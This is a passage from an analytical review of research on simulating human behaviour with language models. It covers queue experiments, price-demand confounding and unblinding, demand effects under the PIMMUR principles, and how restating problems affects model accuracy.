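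Kong and colleagues simulated 208 cohorts of four in Q00 and 442 in Q50, matching the number of markets in the original experiment, where 8 groups in Q00 and 17 in Q50 each played 26 rounds. But each simulated subject made one decision, while each human participant made 26. They justify the change by noting that Kremer and Debo found little learning between rounds. Within a cohort, an order by one simulated subject lengthened the wait for the next, so the model's own choices formed the queue, as people's choices had in the original experiment.

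| Participants | Shortest wait ($\gamma_1$) | Effect of waiting ($\beta_3$) | Hypotheses supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original study | −1.14 (p < 0.01) | 0.85 (p < 0.01) | Both |
| People, South Carolina | −0.84 (p < 0.01) | 0.22 (p = 0.021) | Both |
| People, Michigan | −1.09 (p < 0.01) | 0.69 (p < 0.01) | Both |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 0.59 (p = 0.05) | −0.97 (p = 0.05) | Neither |
| GPT-4o, context formation | −0.77 (p = 0.04) | Not estimable | First only |
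| GPT-4o, formation and navigation | −0.42 (p < 0.01) | 1.60 (p < 0.01) | Both |

### What the model wrote before deciding

With the baseline prompt, uninformed subjects in both conditions calculated the expected payoff of ordering as 4 − wait + 1.75 and compared it with the 4 they would keep by declining. Ordering is better only if the wait is under 1.75 weeks, so they ordered when the wait was 1 week and declined when it was longer. They didn't mention other buyers or treat the wait as information. Their rule is the best possible one in Q00, but they also used it in Q50. Kong and colleagues describe the decisions in the two conditions as identical, which can only be true of the typical subject, because identical decisions would not have produced the differences in the table.

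Context formation made uninformed subjects in Q50 more aware that they were uninformed. They became more cautious and bought less often at the shortest wait, as the first hypothesis predicts, but they still used the same payoff calculation and inferred nothing from the empty queue. No simulated subject in either condition bought at a wait of more than 1, so there was no variation from which to estimate $\beta_3$. People, by contrast, bought less often as the wait grew but never stopped entirely, even in Q00, where every purchase at a longer wait loses money on average.

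With both parts in the prompt, subjects referred to what earlier buyers had done and adjusted their beliefs about quality. They bought less at short waits in Q50 and sometimes bought at longer ones.

The traces show that the same statistical result can have different causes. With context formation, the model passed the first test through general caution, whereas people are supposed to pass it by drawing a conclusion from the queue. But Kong and colleagues describe the traces without counting how many followed each pattern, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its answer.

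Experiments with other models suggest that the baseline failure is not specific to GPT-4o. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models prompts based on the human instructions for the same game, and none passed both tests. At the shortest wait, GPT-4 bought 100% of the time in Q00 and 11.7% in Q50. This drop was far larger than in people, but GPT-4 didn't become more willing to buy at longer waits. Llama 70B responded to the queue at a wait of 2, buying 18.6% of the time in Q00 and 88.5% in Q50, but it almost never bought at longer waits.

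Zhang and colleagues also added "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompt, which made Llama 70B's answers on this game less like people's. Asking for more reasoning evidently doesn't direct that reasoning to the right thing. Here, it may just have led to more careful payoff calculations.

### How close the match is

Kong and colleagues count a hypothesis as replicated if the coefficient has the right sign and is statistically significant. Only the prompt with both parts meets this standard, and its effect is smaller than the original. If people buy 95% of the time in Q00, the original coefficient of −1.14 implies a rate of about 69% in Q50, whereas a coefficient of −0.42 implies 89%.

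On this first hypothesis, context formation alone came closer to the human figure than the two parts together. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.37 for the estimate of −0.77 and 0.16 for −0.42, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. They are no evidence that adding navigation brought the size of GPT-4o's response to an empty queue closer to the human figure.

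The second coefficient, by contrast, is too high. At 1.60, it is nearly twice the original estimate and about seven times the South Carolina estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 2.1, entirely above all three human estimates. Those range from 0.22 to 0.85, so a simulation shouldn't be expected to match one exact number. The comparison is also rough because Davis and colleagues' regressions account for similarities within each group of four, while the formulas in Kong and colleagues' paper don't.

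Whether a result passes also depends on the significance threshold. Zhang and colleagues require p < 0.01. At that threshold, context formation would fail the first hypothesis, but the South Carolina students would fail the second. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, Qwen 32B began to produce results consistent with the published findings on this game. Its weights and instructions had not changed, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a model reasons as people do.

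A better measure would compare purchase rates at each wait in each condition. Across nine experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the whole distributions of models' and people's answers by measuring how far one would have to shift to match the other. They found sizeable gaps even in experiments where the models passed the hypothesis tests.

### The condition nobody ran

The three prompts cover every combination of formation and navigation except navigation alone, although Kong and colleagues' introduction lists that combination too. The experiment therefore shows that adding navigation to formation helps GPT-4o on this game, but it does not show that navigation depends on an accurate context.

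A navigation-only prompt would be easy to make by adding the advice about beliefs and cues to the baseline. If GPT-4o then failed both tests, the claim would have real support. If it passed both, the formation text, which describes the two conditions, would have been unnecessary. It could plausibly pass, because the human instructions already explain the payoffs and the chance of being informed. The formation text mainly adds a contrast with the other condition and a reminder of the subject's own situation. If the adapted instructions still explain the payoffs and the chance of being informed, a model with the navigation advice might well work out the rest.

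One result does suggest that the model needed an accurate picture of its condition. The navigation text is identical in Q00 and Q50, but GPT-4o distinguished between a queue that could carry information and one that couldn't. If it had simply taken "the observable cue" as a hint that long waits are good, it should have responded to the queue the same way in both conditions, and $\beta_3$ would have been near zero. It must therefore have used the description of the condition, although the baseline instructions might have been enough.

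### Whether the cue belongs to the context

In Kong and colleagues' theory, the context includes seeing the wait as a possible sign of quality, but their formation prompt leaves this out. It describes some consumers as informed and others as uninformed, without connecting this to the length of the queue. Of the added text, only the navigation prompt mentions a cue.

This makes the result for context formation hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the prompt left out the most important part of the human representation, so the prompt's failure on the second hypothesis doesn't show that an accurate representation is insufficient. The improvement with the third prompt may have come from better reasoning or from a hint that completed the representation. A prompt with the sentence "Informed buyers order only good products, so the wait can be a sign of quality" and no navigation text would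 help separate the two explanations. If this prompt produced both effects, GPT-4o would have been missing a fact about the task rather than a way of reasoning.

The human participants may have had that fact from the start. Davis and colleagues report that the instructions introduced a simple game in which wait times "can be a signal of quality information". If the simulation's adapted instructions kept this sentence, GPT-4o did not use it until the navigation prompt pointed it out, which favours Kong and colleagues' account. If the adapted instructions dropped it, the simulated baseline subjects had less information than the people they were supposed to imitate, and some of the apparent benefit of navigation came from restoring it.

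### Whether the model remembered the study

Kremer and Debo's article appeared online in December 2015, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training and could then have reproduced the published result without reasoning through the game. Kong and colleagues argue that if memory explained the third prompt's success, the baseline should have succeeded too, because it uses the same model.

The reply shows that GPT-4o does not give the published answer every time it is given the game. But what a model recalls depends on the prompt, and the other two prompts contain stronger cues. The formation text names the conditions Q00 and Q50, as the article does. These labels mean nothing to an ordinary participant, but they could lead a model to recall text about this experiment. The navigation text adds a general version of the published explanation.

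Some evidence suggests that recall is not the whole explanation. The formation prompt already contained the labels, yet GPT-4o still refused every purchase at a wait of more than 1. The traces also describe a change in how subjects reasoned, although a model could write such reasoning while drawing on a remembered result. Kong and colleagues list as a limitation that all their test cases are published studies, which may be in the training data.

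Renaming the conditions A and B would be easy and would remove the most obvious reminder. A more demanding test would change the game so that the published answer is wrong. Chicago Booth mentions that in 2008 the mobile company Orange reportedly had employees pose as customers outside its British shops for an iPhone launch. A new version of the game could include similar insiders, who order only bad products, and tell all the players about them. A long wait would then suggest that the product is bad, but a model that repeated Kremer and Debo's finding would take it as a sign that the product is good.

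## Telling the model the design of the experiment

In the purchasing game, Kong and colleagues' context formation prompt described both experimental conditions, including the one the simulated subject was not in. Human participants rarely get this information, because researchers usually keep them blind to the design of the experiment, its hypothesis or both. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), Gui and Toubia argue that blinding backfires with language models. A model that isn't told which part of the prompt the researchers varied may change its assumptions about other things too. They propose unblinding the model, which means telling it how the experiment works.

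### How a new price can bring a new customer

Suppose researchers want to know how the price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola affects sales. In an experiment with people, they show each respondent a random price. Every respondent already has an income, shopping habits and some memory of what the drink usually costs. Because the prices are assigned at random, the people who see $4 are on average much like the people who see $12, and any systematic difference in purchases must come from the price.

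When a model simulates a customer, it fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the customer's income and memories. In ordinary shopping data, high prices tend to go with expensive shops and expensive competing brands, so a model trained on such data may fill in a different shop at $12 than at $4. The shop also affects whether the customer buys. Researchers who change only the price in the prompt may therefore be comparing different customers in different shops.

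This is confounding. Another factor varies along with the treatment (here the price) and also affects the outcome (the purchase), so its effect gets mixed into the estimate. Gui and Toubia write the outcome as

$$Y = \beta D + U$$

where $D$ is the price, $\beta$ is its causal effect and $U$ is everything else that affects the purchase. Random assignment makes $U$ unrelated to $D$. If the model lets $U$ vary with the price, a comparison across prices gives

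$$\hat{b} = \beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(U, D)}{\text{Var}(D)}$$

Suppose that each extra dollar really lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points. If the model also assumes that competing brands cost more, and this raises the chance by 6 points, the chance will seem to fall by only 4 points per dollar. If the second effect is larger than the first, demand will seem to rise with the price.

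Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompt that gives a price of $12 can be read as a question about what customers do when an experimenter sets the price to $12, written $P(Y \mid do(D))$, or about what they do in places where the price happens to be $12, written $P(Y \mid D)$. The two questions have different answers, but the model receives the same text for both, so it can't get both right. This proof applies to any model, however capable, but it doesn't show that models choose the wrong reading. A model that always treated the price as set by an experimenter would do well in experiments.

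Some inferences from a price are reasonable. A real shopper who sees milk at a tenth of its usual price may suspect that it is about to expire, even if the price was assigned at random, and that suspicion is part of the price's effect. The bias comes from changes that the assigned price couldn't cause in a real respondent, such as a different income or memory of the last price paid.

### Forty products at eleven prices

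To test the argument, Gui and Toubia chose 40 grocery and household products and looked up their regular prices on Walmart's website. They offered each product at 11 evenly spaced prices, from 0% to 200% of its regular price. For the human benchmark, they recruited 1,000 people in the United States, excluded nine of them under criteria set in advance, and asked the rest whether they would buy each product at a randomly drawn price. For the simulation, they told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it one product and one price, and collected 50 answers for every combination.

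People bought less as the price rose, while the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. Gui and Toubia note that a price of zero is probably rare in the training data, but the model's demand curve kept its shape when they left that price out.

They also had the model fill in details the prompt left blank. As the stated price went up, so did the model's figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost and how many days the product had left before it expired. Their argument predicts this pattern. But the model filled in these blanks in separate prompts, so the result doesn't show that it made the same assumptions when it decided whether to buy.

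### Why more detail can backfire

Analysts of ordinary sales data deal with confounding by controlling for covariates, which are background variables such as income or the price of rival products. The obvious equivalent for a simulation is to state these variables in the prompt. Gui and Toubia tried this by generating 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and occupation. The demand curve moved closer to the human one but still didn't match it.

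Fixing the price of a competing product caused a new problem. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included a rival brand at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused if it cost more. Real shoppers don't all check the rival's price, and they care about other things. The simulated customers showed what psychologists call focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Including a covariate in a prompt can change the choice itself, unlike controlling for one in an analysis after people have chosen.

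Gui and Toubia then used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and taken a range of psychological tests. They added the panel members' traits to the prompt step by step and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the model's purchase rate and the human rate across products and prices. An error of 0.10 means the model was off by 10 percentage points on average.

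| Traits in the prompt | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus a score for how readily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus two measures of impatience | 17 | 0.099 |
| Plus risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus seven more, ending with environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait more than halved the error. Most of the later additions raised it again, though it stayed below its original level. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism explains the increase, but they added the traits in only one order, so it may come from particular traits, such as risk aversion, rather than from the number of traits.

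Newer models have similar trouble. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call it user drift. In one of their experiments, a simulated user discusses a book with an assistant that has instructions either to praise it or to run it down. The researchers then ask about the user's race, citizenship or political party, which a chat about a book shouldn't change. They measure drift as

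$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z} \left| p_1(z) - p_0(z) \right|$$

where $p_1(z)$ is the share of users with a given persona who answer $z$ after the praise, and $p_0(z)$ is the share who do so after the criticism. If 60% of users named one party after the praise and 45% did after the criticism, and everyone else named the other party, the drift would be 0.15. Chance alone keeps the measure a little above zero.

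Lin and colleagues found substantial drift in most of the models they tried, including Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran a political survey that put a leading statement before the question. In that survey, adding region, income, education and marital status to the persona at first increased the drift in several models. Adding religion, and then the user's answers to questions chosen for that experiment, reduced it. Some of the drift in the survey may be realistic, because a leading statement could also affect how real people describe their politics. But as in Gui and Toubia's results, relevant details helped and generic ones could do harm.

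### What unblinding changed

Unblinding removes the ambiguity without describing the customer. Gui and Toubia's blinded prompt casts the model as a customer. Their unblinded prompt casts it as "an expert in predicting customer behavior" and explains that a customer is taking a survey in which the price is drawn at random from a stated range, with every price equally likely. The prompt also states that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

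The unblinded prompt reduced the error for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models. The reductions ranged from 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, so the model was still off by about 40 percentage points on average. Adding the spending score to a blind prompt had brought the error down to 0.097. That figure comes from a different human sample and a different prompt, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one well-chosen fact about the customer may reduce the error more than a description of the experiment does.

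Unblinding also helped after fine-tuning. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on their survey data for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 0.134 with blind prompts throughout and 0.113 with unblinded ones. When they added 10,000 Amazon records, all of them purchases, to the training data, the error rose to 0.233 with blind prompts but only to 0.120 with unblinded ones. The survey description may have helped here only by marking which examples came from the survey, as any consistent label might.

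The test has two limitations. The unblinded prompt changes the model's role as well as its information, so either change could have produced the gain. A small average error also doesn't guarantee the right answer to a causal question. A model that gave a 50% chance of purchase at every price might have a modest error even though its answers would imply that price has no effect. Gui and Toubia mention an earlier study of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

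### The replication by Kong, Jin and Zhang

Kong and colleagues repeated the demand study with GPT-4o and kept the model in the role of a customer. Their baseline prompt followed Gui and Toubia's and added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The demand curve was again an inverted U. In their reasoning, simulated customers treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy. This explains the low demand at that price, but not why Gui and Toubia's curve was still an inverted U when a price of zero was excluded.

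The context formation prompt described an experiment in which the researchers manipulated the price in the question, covering 40 products at 11 price levels from 0% to 200% of the regular price. The demand curve now fell steadily, from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. Customers took a price of zero to mean the product was free. Since the role had not changed, this result suggests that describing the design can correct the shape of the curve without switching to forecasting.

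It is less clear which piece of information straightened the curve. The prompt included two facts, that the price varied and that zero was one of the intended prices. A sentence such as "The listed price is correct, even if it is zero" would supply the second fact without mentioning an experiment. If that sentence alone straightened the curve, then confirming the price would be enough, without describing the design.

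Adding reasoning guidance brought no clear improvement. The guidance was to notice what stood out, use it to guide the choice and not "overcomplicate with unnecessary details". Kong and colleagues conclude that context formation is enough for a simple decision with no other players to think about, in contrast to the purchasing game. They report that GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also failed with the baseline and succeeded once the prompt described the design. Success meant producing a falling curve like the human one, which Kong and colleagues approximated from a published graph. This is an easier standard than matching purchase rates product by product. The guidance was also so general that its failure to help is weak evidence about more specific advice.

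### An earlier comparison of settings and payoffs

Researchers had already seen models respond to parts of a prompt that in theory should make no difference. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four two-player games in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The games differ in the ranking of four payoffs: $R$ when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector.

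| | $P > S$ | $S > P$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T > R$ | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
| $R > T$ | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |

A player always earns more by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Prisoner's Delight. In the remaining two games, the best choice depends on what the other player does. Lorè and Heydari placed each game in five settings: a summit between national leaders, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental rules, a talk between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model.

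GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and each of the five settings explained its choices better than any of the games did. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs, but it usually cooperated when $R$ was larger than $T$ and defected otherwise, so it made little distinction between the two games in each row of the table. LLaMa-2 distinguished all four games in three of the settings, although its choices depended more on the setting than GPT-4's did. All three models cooperated more when the setting was a chat between friends.

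In this report's terms, both the setting and the payoffs are task description. The friendship setting changed none of the payoffs, and GPT-4 was instructed to maximise its own gains in a single encounter. It still justified cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma by appealing to trust and shared values. The word "friends" evidently brought other assumptions with it, as a price can. People are sensitive to framing too, so the effect may be realistic. These models are now several generations old, and their rankings matter less than the method of varying the setting and the payoffs separately.

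When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 for explanations, it often mistook other games for the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because that game is common in its training data. A model that matches a prompt to a known experiment may base its answer on descriptions of that experiment in its training data. Telling the model the design could make this more likely.

### Whether an informed subject acts out the result

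Psychologists call the human version of this problem a demand effect. Participants work out what the researchers expect and adjust their behaviour to fit. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists minimising demand effects among the main principles for designing economic experiments with people. Language models are trained on economics textbooks, which say that demand should fall as prices rise. If a prompt reveals that the experiment is about pricing, the model could produce a falling demand curve for that reason alone.

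*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) turns this concern into a standard for simulations of groups. Two of its six principles apply here. Simulated subjects should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researchers will evaluate the results (Unawareness). They should also receive only the essential facts of their situation and the actions open to them, with no cues about how to behave (Minimal-Control). Kong and colleagues' formation prompt clearly breaks the Unawareness principle.

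The paper reports an audit of 576 simulation studies. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the studies' instructions and tried to name each study's goal. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, though the published percentages imply that only about 475 of the studies had instructions complete enough to test. In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, with models such as GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8%. The team takes the rise as a sign that the problem grows with capability, but the two figures come from different sets of studies as well as different models. The test also shows only that a model can guess the goal when asked. A simulated subject might never think about the goal, or might do so without changing its behavior.

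The figure for Minimal-Control is less reliable. On average, the six models judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered the subjects too much, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The models agreed moderately with human judgements on 33 simulations, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They also tended to count ordinary personality traits as steering.

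The reproductions give more direct evidence. One earlier study of fake news had told its simulated subjects to show confirmation bias. When the PIMMUR team removed this instruction, the share who believed the fake story fell from 56% to 33%. Another study had tested social balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy will become friends. When the prompt spelled out the relationships, 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced. When subjects had to work out who liked whom from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. The team attributes this drop to Unawareness, and subjects in the first version did often cite the theory in their reasoning. But subjects in the second version also knew less about who their friends and enemies were, so some of the drop may reflect missing information rather than a lack of awareness.

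Gui and Toubia have a good reply for their own prompt, which tells the model the design but specifies that the customer doesn't know it. The model is like a market researcher forecasting the results of a survey, who is supposed to know how the survey works. Gui and Toubia could add that blinding may not be possible anyway. If recent models can guess the purpose of most studies from the instructions, withholding the design makes the prompt ambiguous without hiding the purpose. Minimal-Control is also a weaker objection to their prompt, since a price range doesn't tell a customer what to do. It is a stronger objection to prompts that write the hypothesis into the reasoning steps.

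The reply doesn't work for Kong and colleagues' version, in which the customer learns that the price is part of an experiment. It also doesn't fully work for the forecaster, who can rely on the textbook too. Comparing the forecasts with real purchase rates helps to check them, but almost any falling curve will be closer to the human data than an inverted U.

Testing all four combinations of role (customer or forecaster) and information (design stated or withheld) would show which change matters. A harder test would use a new experiment in which people did not do what the researchers expected, with results that could not have been in the model's training data. If a model that had been told the design predicted what people did, it could not simply be repeating the hypothesis. If it predicted what the researchers had expected, stating the design would have introduced the same bias that researchers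 use blinding to prevent.

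## Restating a problem while the reasoning instruction stays fixed

Unblinding gives a model new facts. Researchers can also keep the facts the same and change only how the prompt presents them, as psychologists did when they disguised the Tower of Hanoi as a tea ceremony. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics, logic and programming problems in *Same Task, Different Statement*. They gave the models every version with the same instruction to reason step by step, so only the problem statement varied.

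### What a rewrite may change

Zhang and colleagues divide a problem into a statement $x$, a goal $g$ and an evaluation target $a$, which is the correct answer or, for code, a set of tests. A language model turns $(x, g)$ into a new version $(x', g')$ without seeing $a$. The rewrite is legal if it meets four conditions:

- It preserves the facts, quantities, relations and assumptions.
- It preserves the constraints and the objective.
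- It has the same correct answers, in the same format.
- It reveals neither the answer nor intermediate results that would require solving the problem.

Here is a short example problem. Mia cycled away from home along the river at 12 miles an hour, got a puncture, and walked back the same way at 4 miles an hour. The whole trip took four hours. How far from home did she get? The answer is 12 miles, since the ride took one hour and the walk three. It is easy to average the speeds to 8 miles an hour and wrongly answer 16.

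The study uses three kinds of rewrite, which would change Mia's problem like this:

| Kind | What it does | Mia's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Spells out the subgoals | "Mia cycled out at 12 miles an hour and walked back the same way at 4, taking four hours in all. Express the time for each leg in terms of the distance. Then find the distance for which the two times add up to four hours." |
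| Typed reformulation | Presents the task as another type of problem, such as verification or planning | "Which distance passes this check: covering it once at 12 miles an hour and once at 4 takes exactly four hours?" |
| Concept reduction | Removes incidental detail and exposes the structure | "$d/12 + d/4 = 4$, where $d$ is in miles. Find $d$." |

Concept reduction has three levels. The first would remove the river and the puncture from the problem. The second would list the speeds, the total time and the equal length of the two legs. The third would give the equation. No version could state that the ride took one hour, because the solver is supposed to work that out.

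### The problems and the audit

The problems came from eight public benchmarks, including GSM8K for school mathematics, LogiQA for logic and HumanEval for code. GPT-4o sorted them into nine types by what they mainly require. Zhang and colleagues then drew 1,064 problems for analysis and held out another 1,064, taking extra problems from the rarer types. They tested eight models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

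Every rewrite went through automatic checks for problems such as missing numbers and then a review by GPT-4o, and people checked a sample. Two annotators also labelled 240 validated rewrites as legal or illegal and agreed on 95%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

The agreement rate includes rewrites that both annotators judged illegal, as well as those both judged legal. For typed reformulation, the annotators agreed on 93.8% of 80 rewrites, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that both rejected about 15 of them. Some of the typed reformulations in the main results therefore probably changed the task, although the study was designed to keep it the same.

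### Choosing the best version afterwards

Accuracy on the original statements ranged from 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 63.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure as 43.7%, but that is GPT-4o-mini's score in the full results.) Zhang and colleagues then counted a problem as solved if the model answered at least one version correctly, whether the original or a rewrite:

$$\text{Sel}(x,g) = \max\Big\{\text{Acc}(x,g),\ \max_{(x',g')} \text{Acc}(x',g')\Big\}$$

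The models answered between 80.0% and 86.4% of the problems correctly, an average gain of 27.6 percentage points.

Nobody could achieve this gain in practice, because choosing the right version requires knowing the answer. The measure also rises with the number of attempts. A model that guesses at random whether an argument is valid has a $1 - (1/2)^6$, or 98%, chance of being right at least once across six versions of the question, but its guesses don't show which answer is correct.

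To find out how much of the gain came from extra attempts, Zhang and colleagues ran controls on GPT-4o-mini:

| What the model could try | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of the three kinds of rewrite | 76.0% |

Extra attempts at the original wording account for about 11 of the 32 points between the first and last rows, and free paraphrases add less than 6 more. The three kinds of rewrite evidently lead to correct answers that repetition and free paraphrasing do not. That could be because the rewrites are better statements of the problem, or only because they differ more from each other and so lead to different mistakes. Variety can raise a score based on the best of several attempts even if no version is better on average.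 The controls also cover only one model, which had one of the largest gaps.

Decomposition gives a fairer comparison because each problem had only one decomposed version, so no one could pick the best version after seeing the results. Decomposing every problem raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. The published averages imply that it corrected wrong answers on 12.2% of problems and made correct answers wrong on 7.7%. Much of the net gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which improved by 19.3 points. The other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points, although one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

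### Matching the rewrite to the problem

The best kind of rewrite depended on the type of problem. These are the changes in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, pooled over the eight models:

| Type of problem | Best-suited rewrite | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Search: find items that fit | Decomposition | +8.7 |
| Classification: choose among options | Decomposition | +16.7 |
| Explanation: account for a fact | Concept reduction | +33.7 |
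| Causality: judge a cause | Concept reduction | +23.2 |
| Planning: make a schedule | Typed reformulation | +33.6 |
| Computation: calculate | Concept reduction, narrowly | +6.8 |

Typed reformulation also worked best for optimisation, design and verification problems, but it cut accuracy by 24.6 points on search problems and 23.6 points on classification problems.

The gains are not directly comparable. The figure for concept reduction counts the best of three levels, so it includes some of the same hindsight as the overall ceiling. Typed reformulation could also have several versions, but decomposition had no such advantage. The losses from typed reformulation are more convincing because they occurred even though the measure favoured it. Rewrites that changed the task may explain some of these losses.

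Two examples show how typed reformulation can help or hurt. In the first, GPT-4o-mini had to write code that adds a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. Its code changed the existing list and failed the test. When the problem was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model's code returned a new list and passed. The second problem was about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewording turned it into something like a policy evaluation, and the model, which had answered the original correctly, got it wrong.

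### Choosing before the model answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these patterns could guide the choice of rewrite in advance. For each held-out problem, they gave GPT-4o the text, the subject area, and a fixed table of which rewrites had suited which problem types. GPT-4o could infer the type and pick a rewrite, or keep the original if it was unsure. A filter then discarded poor rewrites.

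This procedure rewrote 199 of the 1,064 problems (18.7%) and raised accuracy on them by an average of 11.0 points. Accuracy over all the problems rose from 61.7% to 63.8%, which is what one would expect from that gain on the rewritten problems.

When GPT-4o chose without the table, it rewrote 208 problems and accuracy on them fell by 5.6 points. This comparison may overstate the table's value, because the paper describes the filter for the other procedures but not for this one. A better comparison is with random choices that had the same filter and a similar mix of rewrites. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the 193 problems rewritten that way.

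The gains varied widely between models. With the table, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points on the rewritten problems, while GPT-5-mini gained 2.0 points on them and only 0.1 over the full set. For GPT-4o-mini, random choices did slightly better than the table. The gains were concentrated in logic, with almost none in code.

Some of the figures for choosing without the table are inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B reportedly lost 1.0 points on the rewritten problems but 6.7 over the full set, although four-fifths of the problems kept their original wording. The 6.7-point loss must come partly from something other than the rewrites.

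### Rewriting when the answers disagree

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, decide whether to rewrite a problem by checking whether the model's answers agree, a signal that doesn't depend on the type of problem. Their method, PIVOT, has the model answer the original problem twice and stops if the answers agree. If they differ, the model answers twice more, and PIVOT stops if the new pair agrees. If not, the same model rewrites the problem in simpler words and solves the new version once, with the same reasoning prompt.

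The chance that two answers match is $\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time produces matching answers in 68% of pairs. If its answers are spread evenly over four options, only 25% of pairs match. Repeated disagreement therefore suggests that the model has no consistent answer, although a consistent answer can still be wrong.

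Lin and colleagues compared rewriting with majority voting, which takes the most common of six answers to the original. They used Qwen3-8B on the benchmark MATH500:

| Group of problems | One answer | Vote of six | One rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair agreed | 94.2% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Second pair agreed | 65.2% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Neither pair agreed | 33.3% | 39.7% | 68.3% |

Rewriting the problem roughly doubled accuracy where the model's answers kept differing, but lowered it slightly where the first two answers agreed. PIVOT scored 92.8% on the whole benchmark without access to the correct answers. Six attempts at each original problem would have scored 91.6%, even if the correct answer were picked whenever one appeared. This comparison is better evidence than the 80.0–86.4% ceiling that restating a problem can lead to answers that repeated attempts miss.

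Across seven mathematics benchmarks, PIVOT beat the best alternative by 2.9 to 6.9 points, depending on the model, when responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens. At a limit of 16,000, the lead shrank to between 2.0 and 4.2 points. A single ordinary attempt by Qwen3-8B at the higher limit averaged 76.2%, slightly more than PIVOT's 75.8% at the lower one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simpler problem statements that let the model finish within a tight limit.

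Simplifying a problem can also remove information needed to solve it. In one problem, 50 people join a football club, 60 join a table tennis club and 70 join at least one of them. The question is how likely a member of the football club is to be in the table tennis club too. The answer is 0.8, since 40 of the 50 are in both. The rewrite kept the question but dropped all three numbers, so the model made up its own and answered 1/3. On the hardest group of problems in another benchmark, a rewriting prompt that forbade shortening cut the rate of harmful rewrites from 2.8% to 1.4% and still fixed almost as many answers.

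### Whether a rewrite contains reasoning guidance

The decomposed version of Mia's problem includes an instruction to express the time for each leg in terms of the distance. This instruction is reasoning guidance, even though it appears in the problem statement, because it prescribes a mental step. Zhang and colleagues allow rewrites to add subgoals and change the suggested route to a solution. The amount of reasoning guidance in the prompt therefore changed even though their reasoning instruction stayed fixed.

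Typed reformulation is harder to classify. "Which distance passes this check?" only asks a question, but it encourages the solver to try distances instead of setting up an equation. In the list example, asking what the list should look like afterwards might settle an ambiguity about what the code should return, in which case the rewrite added information about the task.

Concept reduction doesn't tell the solver how to reason, but the rewritten problem can contain some of the reasoning. The equation for Mia's trip follows from the original facts, and deriving it is most of what solving the problem requires. If a more capable model writes the equation for a weaker one, any improvement in the answers may come only from the stronger model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe the rewriter only as "an LLM". PIVOT uses the same model for rewriting and solving, so its gains can't come from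 a stronger model, though the rewriting step still lets the model reason about the problem an extra time.

In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared giving a model a representation with having it construct one. They kept the manual and the available actions fixed in several simple games and changed how the prompt described the current state. In one game, an agent had to find an object in a grid of rooms and pick it up. Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded in 24% of runs with a text description and 68% when it also drew its own map in text characters. With a correct map from the simulator, it succeeded in 16%.

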